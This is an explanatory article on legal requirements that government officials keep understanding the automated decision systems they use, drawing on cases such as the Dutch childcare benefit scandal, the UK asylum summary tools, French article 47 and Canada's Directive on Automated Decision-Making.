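# Requirements that humans keep understanding automated decisions in government

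## What it means for a government to understand its automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or gives an official a score, ranking or recommendation to use in making one. Governments use these systems in deciding who receives a benefit, who gets a visa and whom a fraud team investigates. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether the law should require continuing checks that the people responsible for such a system still understand it. Continuing understanding means that these people can predict and explain the system's behaviour and find errors in it, even as the system, its data and the staff change. An agency can lose this understanding without changing any code, for instance when the two analysts who knew the system take other jobs.

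### Kinds of system

The oldest kind of automated decision-making applies fixed rules that people wrote. The software behind Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, compared recipients' reported income with tax records and raised debts from the differences. Such programs involve no AI, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts them as automated decision-making (EDPS, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Anyone who can read the rules can in principle work out what the program will do with a given file, though this becomes impractical if the rulebook is long enough.

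Developers build a learned risk score by feeding an algorithm old case files with known outcomes. The algorithm finds patterns that predict those outcomes, and the developers then freeze the result and apply it to new people. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed one in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Because no one wrote the scoring rule, people can't look up the reasoning behind it. They learn how the score behaves by studying its results across many cases.

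A self-learning system revises its own decision rules from data while in use, without a person approving each change. The best-known government example is the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored every application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. An application scored higher the more it resembled earlier ones that the authority had classed as incorrect. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Low income became another, according to press investigations that NL Times reported in *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). The authority acknowledged using income, with varying thresholds, since at least March 2016. The government stopped using the model in July 2020, as a minister confirmed in the official gazette, Officiële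 Bekendmakingen.

Language models, the newest kind of system, generate text. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses two such tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other answers officials' questions about conditions and policy in the country of origin. The Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that both are built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither tool has a list of factors to inspect, and the same transcript may produce a different summary on a second run.

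### Full and partial automation

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes between full and partial automation. A decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone. It is partially automated when the system contributes by giving an officer information, producing an assessment, or settling one step in a series that leads to the final decision. A summary that an officer reads while judging eligibility counts as partial automation, but a program that only applies a statutory age limit does not, because it replaces no judgment.

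A Government of Canada review of the directive found, however, that the difference between recommending a decision and making one was unclear, and that departments were confused about when the rules applied to them. The 2023 text drops the word "recommend" and covers any tool an agency uses to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client".

One system can also decide some cases automatically and send others to an official without giving reasons. The Dutch tax authority automatically approved low-scoring childcare applications and flagged the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no information about why the score was high.

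It takes evidence to establish how much of a partially automated decision the official makes. Durham's officers made the final decisions about suspects but often followed the score, and an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police accepted its rating in 95% of cases. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether such high agreement means the tool is good or reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS therefore advises agencies to presume that a system is automated wherever officials rely heavily on its advice.

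The British asylum tools have prompted the same argument. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, said that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from campaigners and academics, argued that the tool still shapes what officials notice, because they read its summary before deciding. They added that no rule obliges anyone to check the summary against the transcript. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office introduced the tool to help officials familiarise themselves with a file faster. The summary is a modest convenience for an official who reads everything closely, but one who skims will know the case mostly from the summary.

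### Who has to understand, and what

"Understanding" covers at least two kinds of knowledge. Understanding a case means knowing why the system gave this result for this person. Understanding the system means knowing how it behaves across cases, where it fails and what its last change altered. According to the National Law Review's summary, European data protection guidance similarly distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how a model operates, from explainability, which concerns why it produced a particular result. Different people need different amounts of each kind of understanding.

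| Who | About a case | About the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding official | Whether this output fits this person's file | Where outputs tend to go wrong, and how to overrule them |
| Agency | Which version and which data produced a disputed result | Where errors fall, on whom, and what the last change altered |
| Auditor or court | Whether the result was lawful | Whether the agency's account of the system survives testing |
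| Affected person | Why the result came out as it did, and how to challenge it | Usually no more than a general description |

People can understand individual decisions without understanding the system that produces them. An official who reads files one at a time might see that a claimant scored high because of a late form and an irregular income, but never discover that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers as a group. Finding this out requires comparing hundreds of files, which is normally the agency's job. Conversely, an analyst who knows the precise error rate for seasonal workers may not know why a particular fruit picker lost a payment.

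The EDPS says training for the deciding official should cover the system's capabilities and limits, a sample of cases in which it failed, and how to take back control. Auditors and courts have a more basic need for access to the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep every released version of it. Without the version used at the time, nobody can re-run a decision from two years ago. The government must also retain the right to test the released versions and to bring in outside reviewers.

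### Three duties that are easy to confuse

Laws on automated government decisions impose three different duties: to have a person approve each decision, to explain a decision to the person it affects, and to maintain an understanding of the system. Canada's directive contains a form of all three. Its 2023 text ranks systems from Level I, where impacts are brief and minor or absent, to Level IV, where they are very high and irreversible, and it imposes stricter duties at higher levels.

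A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but the system may act without one at Levels I and II. This is a duty of human review, meaning that an official with the authority to change an output must examine it. Lawyers call the standard that separates real review from routine approval "meaningful human involvement". Departments owe explanations to the client. For more consequential systems, they must give plain-language reasons with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The requirement closest to continuing understanding is staff training. Departments must train employees in the system's design and function so that they can "review, explain and oversee its operations". Level II requires only documentation. Level III adds courses, and only Level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify completion. Staff can complete a course without being able to find the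 system's errors, and the text does not require departments to test for that ability.

An agency can meet any one of these duties and fail the others. The Dutch civil servants reviewed high-scoring applications by hand but knew nothing about the score. An agency can send every rejected applicant a letter that accurately explains the reasons and still not know that its error rate has doubled. A well-tested system might renew permits without any official's approval while the team overseeing it knows exactly where it fails. Having a human sign every decision is a separate duty from understanding those decisions, so a minister who is asked about understanding doesn't answer the question by pointing to the signatures.

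### Why a check at launch is not enough

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 claimants and uses a machine-learning model to score them for possible fraud. The model flags 500 people, and officials investigate each one. A staff manual explains which patterns tend to produce a flag and which flags usually have an innocent explanation. The agency then retrains the model on newer cases, and it now flags 800 people. Of these, 450 were flagged before and 350 are new, while 50 people from the old list are no longer flagged. A manager who looks only at the totals sees 300 more flags, but 400 people have changed status. The manual has not been updated, so it does not describe why the 350 new people were flagged, and they make up about 44% of the files officials now have to investigate.

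Those counts don't show that the new version is worse, because that depends on what investigators find. Suppose that 40% of the old flags, or 200 out of 500, led to real fraud. Suppose this rate holds for the 450 people who remain on the list but is only 10% among the 350 newly flagged. The new version then finds 180 + 35 = 215 frauds, 15 more than before, but investigators also pursue 585 honest claimants, up from 300. A minister might accept or reject that trade-off, but somebody has to notice it first. Neither human review of all 800 files nor an accurate letter of explanation to each claimant would reveal it. An official who still expects 40% of flags to be correct will press the newly flagged claimants too hard.

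Officials may not notice by themselves when their software changes. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested a similar question by asking 252 people to match historical portraits with the help of a face-recognition model. After each of eight rounds, participants judged whether the model had changed since the last. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance, even though the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20. The participants were recruited online, had a few minutes' experience and saw a new photograph almost every round, so an official with years on one system might well do better. Still, the result gives little reason to rely on staff to detect an unannounced update.

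Missing an update can cause harm because people keep relying on habits they formed with the earlier version. People who work with an advisory system learn by experience which of its outputs to trust, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) formalises this as a mapping from each input to "trust" or "don't trust". An update can raise overall accuracy and still make the mapping unreliable, if it introduces errors where people had learned to trust the system. The EDPS, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), tells institutions to re-evaluate human oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

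That leaves open what counts as an update. Canada exempts systems older than April 2020 from its directive until a department significantly modifies them, and it does not count retraining as such a modification unless it significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. Someone at the invented agency would already have to understand the system to judge whether 350 new names are significant.

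When an agency buys its software, it may not even control when it changes. The Home Office's asylum tools run on a supplier's model, and Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that no published government document names the model, so outsiders cannot tell from official publications whether the version in use is the one the ministry tested. The pilot results are also a poor guide to daily use, mainly because specialists screened out bad summaries in the pilot and now check very few. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists in the pilot read every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even then, 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest. After the rollout in April 2026, the Open Rights Group found, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries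 produced up to July. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so the 9% and 22% error rates may not measure quite the same thing.

Officials' understanding of a system can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. If a large employer closes, thousands of honest people apply with a sudden fall in income, a pattern that may have been rare and suspicious in the data from which the score was learned. When parliament changes an eligibility threshold, a fixed-rule program keeps applying the old one until someone edits it. Staff also leave, and new officials get the manual but not their predecessors' sense of which flags to doubt. This is a reason for recurring training even where nothing technical has changed.

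### Four views

One view is that an agency may use only systems it can explain. A second would permit systems that are harder to explain, as long as trained officials keep understanding them. A third relies on testing and public review, and treats officials' understanding as secondary. A fourth holds that the burdens of such requirements outweigh their benefits. Supporters of these views disagree about whether human and civil rights require continuing understanding, whether it would have prevented the failures already on record, whether officials can maintain it, and how an agency could test whether they have.

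## The view that an agency may use only systems it can explain

Supporters of this view argue that public power differs from private power because a legislature gives an agency authority to grant or refuse a benefit on certain grounds. The agency must be able to show that it acted on those grounds. If nobody there can explain why the software cut a payment, nobody can show that the cut followed from the law rather than from a programming error or a quirk in old data. Even if the new payment happened to be correct, supporters would object because the agency reached it without using the judgment that the legislature entrusted to it.

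### Reasons and delegated power

The American law professor Danielle Citron developed the procedural side of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). The US Constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the state takes away benefits such as welfare. Citron argued that automation was weakening both protections. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so the agency could not give reasons in the notice. Hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. Programmers also changed the law by accident when they turned it into code. Colorado's benefits software ended the public health insurance of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no statute authorised, and it made caseworkers ask people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars.

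Citron's main remedy was the audit trail, a record of every fact and rule that the system applied at each step. With this record, an agency could tell a patient that it ended her insurance because of an asset limit, and her lawyer could reply that the law contains no such limit. Citron also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the system, and vendors to publish their source code. She thought agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion. A statute that says an official "may" do something is one sign of discretion.

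Finding out how a program reaches its decisions can be expensive, and US courts consider that expense. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, they weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a program stopped one claimant's $3,000 benefit. A court that considered only this claimant would refuse to order the work. Citron argued that courts should also count the other people a correction would help, and if the same fault hit 1,000 claimants, $3 million would be at stake. This argument works well for software that applies written rules, since an expert can find the faulty rule and a programmer can fix it for everyone. It is less convincing for a learned risk score, because the audit trail would record inputs and arithmetic and might contain nothing that a lawyer would recognise as a ground for the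 decision.

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) focus on the agency's authority rather than the claimant's rights. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress delegates much of that power to agencies. The usual justification is that agencies build up expertise that legislators lack and can respond quickly when conditions change. Courts defer to agencies for similar reasons. They argue that an agency whose officials don't understand its software has lost that expertise, and has also lost flexibility because the officials can't adapt the software. Congress would then have no more reason to delegate to the agency than to hire the software company directly.

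Calo and Citron's leading example is Arkansas. In 2016 the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors that the claimants' side then found. The designers and vendors could not or would not explain it either. Calo and Citron distinguish this from ordinary outsourcing, where a contractor can still know the subject, give reasons and adjust to new circumstances.

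Calo and Citron concede that these cases, which come from lawsuits, probably involve the most egregious systems, though they suspect that many other failures never reach court. They want agencies to adopt technology where it strengthens the agencies' expertise, and do not want to ban automation. They accept that officials could in principle become experts in the systems they run, but two decades of evidence had made them sceptical. Their argument is therefore at least as good a case for a duty to understand systems as for a ban on systems that nobody can explain, and French law contains elements of both.

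### The French rule

France's data protection law of 1978 barred public bodies from making fully automated decisions about individuals. In 2018 the government sought an exception, arguing that for some decisions, such as calculating income tax, people's rights could be protected without an official's involvement. A group of senators challenged the resulting law, arguing that if the administration used self-learning algorithms, it would not know the rules behind its own decisions. They also said that the government would be handing its power to make regulations to software that wrote its own rules.

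The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), upheld the law. The Conseil, which reviews statutes before they take effect, read the law as allowing an algorithm to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the responsible body has set in advance. It also relied on several conditions:

- The decision must state that the agency used an algorithm, and the agency must describe its main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
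- The person must be able to appeal to the agency, which may not then rely solely on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health or political opinions.

The Conseil also required the responsible body to ensure its mastery (*maîtrise*) of the processing and of its changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the processing to them. It therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an administrative decision about an individual.

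To explain to a claimant in March why the agency refused her in January, officials must know which rules applied in January. If the system has since rewritten its rules and nobody checked or recorded the change, officials can at best describe how it works now. Mastery of changes is therefore a form of continuing understanding. However, the Conseil derived this requirement from the claimant's right to an explanation and did not address the agency's need to find errors that no claimant has noticed.

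The exclusion applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis of a decision, so an agency may still let a self-learning system advise an official. It also applies only to changes that nobody controls and validates. Suppose the invented agency's retrained fraud model, which added 350 people to its list, could stop payments by itself. The agency would not breach the exclusion if a manager approved the new version first. The decision does not define validation, so the manager could approve the new version after reading one page of totals. That manager would probably still fail the wider duty of mastery, because they could not tell any of the 350 people why the model had picked them.

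Parliament may have meant to rule out more than self-revising software. Paula Forteza, the deputy who reported on the bill in the lower house, proposed the words about explaining in detail. In *Amendement n° CL237*, Forteza (2018) wrote that they would stop agencies from making automatic decisions with algorithms they no longer master and cannot explain, and gave deep learning as an example. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Developers can freeze such a network before an agency uses it, so that it never revises its rules and falls outside the exclusion that the Conseil spelled out. On Forteza's account, an agency still could not lawfully base a decision solely on a frozen network if it could not explain the results. Whether an agency may use one this way therefore depends largely on how detailed an explanation the courts demand.

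The duty of mastery is now in article 47 of the 1978 law. France's administrative code adds duties that apply whenever an algorithm contributes to a decision about an individual, even if an official makes the decision. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's independent ombudsman for public services, sets out these duties. An agency must tell people that it used an algorithm. If they ask, the agency must also tell them how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, which parameters and weights were applied to their case, and what operations the algorithm carried out. A missing notice can make the decision void, but the code has no penalty for an agency that gives the notice and then withholds the details.

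The duty to disclose weights could restrict learned models even when they only advise. The Défenseur cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who thinks that the exact weighting of factors in a machine-learning model will remain a mystery and that explanation methods can only approximate it. The Défenseur concludes that the use of learning algorithms is open to question even for partly automated decisions. This is an ombudsman's interpretation and does not bind the courts. It fits neural networks better than simple additive scores, whose weights are easy to state. Developers can print every weight in a neural network too, but a single weight rarely corresponds to a single fact about the claimant.

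### How the rule works in practice

A complaint about Affelnet, the software that assigns French pupils to upper secondary schools, shows the value and limits of an explanation. In the first round of 2021, the system rejected all of one girl's choices. Her parents were surprised because her marks were good, and they asked for the information behind the decision. It turned out that the system had recorded her marks as zero. The education authority corrected the error but gave the Défenseur no evidence that the commission meant to assist with placements had looked at her file. The Défenseur concluded that the decision had been fully automated, although the official rules described the algorithm as an aid.

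Affelnet awards points for known criteria, and a parent can see what is wrong with a score of zero. The authority could easily have explained its system, but its staff did not notice the error until the family asked. Staff still have to check an explainable system for mistakes, even though the mistakes are easier to find.

The rule also has a gap, as the Affelnet case shows. The strictest French safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so an agency can avoid them by calling its software an aid. Many universities use an algorithm to rank the applicants they receive through Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. The Conseil constitutionnel has held that they may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. But admissions commissions have about a month to review applications, and in 2018 the university Paris I received 14,777 for its law degree. The Défenseur doubts that commissions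 can examine every file, and recommends binding criteria for what counts as human intervention.

Sciences Po Bordeaux, which selects students through the same platform, comes closer to what supporters of explainable systems have in mind. It wrote its own ranking algorithm, which scores applicants partly on the gap between their marks and their class average. Its designer, Vincent Tiberj, calls this a sociological choice and says it favours schools with a mix of pupils in each class. In 2023, pupils from schools in a national outreach scheme made up 19% of the applicants whom this algorithm rated admissible, compared with 3% under the education ministry's standard tool. Someone who dislikes the result can argue with the policy behind it, because the institution knows the policy and can defend it. The vast majority of institutions use the ministry's tool, and the Défenseur notes that administrations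 often lack the time and programming skills to do otherwise.

An agency that knows how its system works is not necessarily obliged to share that knowledge. France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, scores recipients to decide whom to check for errors and fraud. According to *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to the government by the deputy Catherine Couturier, the software gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the coefficients up and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Few learned models are easier to explain, but the fund refused to disclose the version in use. The commission that advises on access to public documents supported the refusal on the ground that fraudsters could exploit the details, though it favoured releasing the variables of retired models.

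Campaigners have challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group and one of the claimants, told the court that the fund published its newest model on 15 January 2026 but still defended the secrecy of its code in a brief five days later. The group also says that an internal study from 2025 acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. If this is right, the fund could explain its model and knew of a serious problem with it, so the dispute is more about fairness and disclosure than understanding. It is unclear whether article 47 covers such a score, because the score selects people for checks and does not itself decide their benefits. The Défenseur has raised this question in light of a European ruling on credit scores.

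### Restricting the technology or the kind of decision

France mainly restricts which algorithms agencies may use. If an agency can master and explain an algorithm, and the algorithm uses no sensitive data, the agency may let it make almost any kind of administrative decision. The rapporteur in the Sénat had proposed limiting the kind of decision instead. Software could have decided alone only when it strictly applied legal rules to facts that someone had already established and classified by other means. It could have calculated a couple's benefit, for example, but not decided whether two people sharing a flat were a couple. Parliament did not adopt this limit, but other countries have rules closer to it.

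| Rule | Limit on the decision | Limit on the technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, article 47 | No use of sensitive data | The agency must master the algorithm and explain its results; no self-revision without validation |
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | A legal provision must allow automation, and the decision must involve no discretion or margin of judgment | None |
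| Finland, 2023 amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act | The matter must not need case-by-case consideration | People must write the processing rules in advance |
| Italy, article 14 of Law 132/2025 | AI may only support a decision, and a person remains solely responsible for it | People affected must be able to know how the AI works, and its use must be traceable |

The German provision is close to Citron's view that agencies should not automate discretion. A court can apply it without technical knowledge, because the court only has to read the statute that governs the decision. But the provision would let an opaque model decide a non-discretionary matter if a legal provision allowed it, and would stop a transparent program from deciding a discretionary one. It governs only full automation, and Germany regulates tax and social benefits separately. The equivalent section for social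 benefits allows full automation even of discretionary decisions, as long as nothing about the individual case calls for an official to handle it.

Finland restricts both which decisions an agency may automate and which technology it may use. Because people must write the rules, an agency cannot let a learned model decide a case, even one that its developers have frozen and tested. A companion law on information management requires agencies to document an automated process, test it before use and monitor its quality afterwards. Of the four countries, Finland comes closest to the strict form of the first view, at least for decisions that software makes alone. The drawback is that agencies cannot use machine learning for these decisions even where it would work better.

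Italy's rule is broader in one respect, because it covers AI that only supports an official. But its requirement that a person be solely responsible is mainly a duty of human review. The rule also requires that people can know how the AI works, which is closer to the French duty but concerns those affected by a decision more than the officials who make it.

German law also has more permissive approaches to learned systems. In 2022 the state of Schleswig-Holstein passed a law that allows public bodies to use data-driven technologies, subject to requirements of transparency and human control. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found that provisions in Hesse and Hamburg allowing the police to analyse large collections of data automatically were unconstitutional, because they set too few limits on such a serious intrusion. The court did not forbid self-learning systems, but it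 said the police may use them only with special procedural safeguards that protect people adequately even though the system's workings are traceable only to a limited extent. It treated limited traceability as a risk that other protections might offset, unlike the French Conseil, which treated a lack of mastery as a reason to exclude a system.

### A weaker duty in English law

English law has no general requirement that an agency be able to explain its systems. UK data protection law gives people safeguards against significant decisions that software makes alone, but those safeguards do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older common-law duty covers part of the gap.

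The duty comes from a 1970s dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so he had not adequately informed himself.

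Huq applies the same reasoning to an official who acts on a recommendation from AI. The reliability of a machine-learning system depends on its training data, its design and the quality of its testing. An official who relies heavily on its output therefore needs to know about the system as well as the case, in particular whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task. How much the official must find out depends on the statute and on how far they rely on the system.

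Courts enforce this duty lightly. Under *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the leading modern case, the public authority decides what to ask and how far to pursue it. Even if further inquiry would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, and the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it. For example, specialists now check very few of the British asylum summaries. An applicant challenging this would have to show that no reasonable ministry could have been satisfied with so little checking. The ministry would presumably answer that its officials must read all the evidence anyway.

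According to Huq, the administrative lawyer Paul Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the irrationality test provides enough protection, and suggests as an alternative that courts review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test can already provide this protection, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about the system becomes, and the harder it is to act rationally without that information.

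The disagreement matters most when an agency has been careless but not absurd. For example, an agency might test its software properly at launch, then accept three updates without testing again. A judge applying the irrationality test might well accept this, whereas closer review would require the agency to justify it. Even on Craig's approach, the duty would require less than the French rule, because an agency could meet the duty with good test results, without explaining the individual case.

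### Does an explainable system have to be less accurate?

Critics say that limiting agencies to systems they can explain sacrifices accuracy. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that algorithms offer the prospect of more accurate, data-driven decisions, and that responsible automation would advance the values that administrative law already protects. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and an opaque model gets two percentage points more of them right than the best explainable one. Using the explainable model would let the agency give everyone a proper reason, but it would also produce 200 more wrong decisions a year, and some of the people who received them might prefer the opaque model.

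Critics can also point out that human officials can't always explain their decisions either. The Défenseur des droits acknowledges that officials sometimes used opaque procedures to decide matters such as nursery places, and that software can force an administration to write down its criteria. But this mostly supports using software with explicit criteria, and gives little support to using a model whose criteria nobody can state.

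The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an agency usually gives up no accuracy by using a system it can explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts such as age, income and past convictions. One example was COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On records from a Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check those rules in a minute and spot a wrong entry in their own record.

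Rudin also objected to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. The second model cannot match the first in every case, because if it did, the agency could use it instead. Some of its explanations must therefore be wrong, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is. If the French rule requires an explanation to describe how the algorithm actually treated the person, an approximation may not satisfy it, however intelligible it is.

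A large study supports Rudin on the kind of prediction that welfare agencies often want to make. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, gave 160 research teams detailed records on more than 4,000 American families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and whether the household would face eviction. Many teams used complex machine learning with thousands of variables. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark with four variables, and none was very accurate. For outcomes like these, an agency loses very little accuracy by insisting on a simple model.

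A lawmaker who requires a simple type of model can't assume that officials will understand it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood different models in two public policy settings and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which fits Rudin's claim. But people did not understand the supposedly interpretable models any better than the opaque ones, and more information about a model sometimes confused them.

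Rudin's claim may become less true as large neural networks get better at making predictions from ordinary tables of data. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presents one such network, which outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The study did not concern benefit claims, and an advantage on standard test problems might shrink on an agency's own records, but agencies do keep these kinds of tables.

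Nobody can settle for all agencies at once how much more accurate opaque models are than interpretable ones, but each agency can measure the difference on its own cases. Rudin proposed that no one should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This rule seems easy to justify, since an agency that hasn't made the comparison can't know that it needs the opaque model. If the gap is large, the agency and its critics at least know how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model.

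The size of the gap needed to justify an opaque system depends on what makes public power legitimate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue that much writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other good things, including accuracy and expertise. They look instead to consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Their criticism applies to a defence of opaque systems that rests on accuracy alone, and also to Calo and Citron, who base an agency's authority largely on what its officials know. A parliament that knowingly approved an opaque system might make it legitimate if democratic authorisation is what counts, but a standard of public reason would presumably still require the agency to give people grounds they could assess.

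The accuracy objection is hardest to answer where the data are text. Rudin's claim concerns structured data, and no list of rules or table of points can summarise an asylum interview. An agency has no interpretable model for this task, so if it followed the first view strictly, its officials would have to read the transcripts without the tool.

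## The view that trained officials must keep understanding the system

Supporters of this view would let an agency use an opaque model, such as one that summarises asylum interviews, as long as competent people monitor it, know its limits and can overrule it. They drop the requirement that someone be able to explain how the model produced each result, but they expect more of the staff, who must keep their knowledge of the system up to date for as long as the agency uses it. Canada, the European Union and the United States have each written parts of this view into their rules, though they mostly regulate training and authority, which are easier to check than understanding.

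### Why supporters would accept an opaque system

Supporters want officials to know a risk score the way doctors once knew aspirin. Doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts in the body, but they could use it sensibly because they knew the dose, the side effects and which patients should avoid it. Even if nobody at the invented benefits agency can say why a neural network treats a late form as suspicious, an analyst can discover from past cases that flags on seasonal workers are usually wrong. An official who knows this can treat the next such flag with caution.

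One reason to require trained officials, rather than collect the same facts through testing alone, is that a test covers only the problems its designers thought of. After a large employer closes, for example, the officials who open the files will probably see the pattern of sudden falls in income before the next scheduled test. They will recognise that it points to a fault only if they know roughly what the score reacts to. Officials also need this knowledge to decide when to overrule the system. If they do not know where it fails, they can only guess, and accepting the output is usually safer for their careers.

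DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the European rules, describes how working conditions also push reviewers to accept a system's output. An organisation may call the output a recommendation and still demand more justification from a reviewer who disagrees with it than from one who agrees. In a busy office, acceptance then becomes routine. The firm concludes that reviewers need authority, competence, independence, time and information. If an official had eight minutes for each file, and could agree with one click but had to write a ten-minute memo to disagree, more training would do little for her because she would have no time to act on what she knows.

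The same commentary sets a sensible limit on this view. If people must often intervene to stop a system from doing harm, the organisation should reconsider the system. Trained staff can catch the occasional bad result from a generally sound tool, but they are a poor substitute for one.

Those who want agencies to use only explainable systems will object that the claimant still isn't told why the model flagged her. Supporters can answer that the official makes the decision and can give reasons from the file. This answer works only if the official actually reconsiders the case, so the view depends heavily on whether officials can maintain the understanding it requires. The view also does not specify who must understand the system, and an agency may be tempted to treat the maintenance team's knowledge as if everyone at the agency had it.

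### Canada's duties by impact level

Canada's directive is the most detailed attempt to match officials' training to the stakes of a decision. It covers rule-based software as well as machine learning, and makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for compliance. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets these requirements:

| Level | Staff training | Final decision | Outside experts who review the system | Who approves its use |
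| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | None | Software may decide | None | No special approval |
| II | Documentation on design and function | Software may decide | At least one | No special approval |
| III | Documentation and completed courses | A human | At least one | The head of the department |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | A human | At least two | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

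Even at Level IV, a department can comply by keeping a list of who finished the course, which does not show whether they understood it. The text sets no interval for recurring courses and does not tie them to changes in the system, so a department could update the model a month after its annual course and not train staff on the change until the following year.

A department finds a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Government of Canada's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers to 65 questions about risk add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about the effects of the decision up to 52. Questions about the algorithm, including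 whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning in use, carry only 15, so an opaque model adds at most about 9% of the possible score. Canada therefore treats opacity as one moderate risk among several, while French law bars an algorithm that nobody can master from deciding alone.

Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 75 points. A department that earns at least 60 of those points (80%) may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 93 risk points (55% of the maximum) is at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 79 points (47%), which puts it at Level II. The department must then give its staff documentation but no courses, and the software may make final decisions by itself. Some reward for good safeguards is reasonable, but this one lets the department drop two of the human safeguards, and the department can earn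 it through audit trails and privacy measures that do not help an official recognise a bad result.

Under the guide, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is strict for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit, but lenient for questions about risk. A department that does not know whether its supplier's model keeps learning would presumably get the same score as one that has checked and found that it doesn't, so ignorance of the system can reduce the duty to understand it. Outside reviewers are supposed to catch such answers, but Level I systems don't have any.

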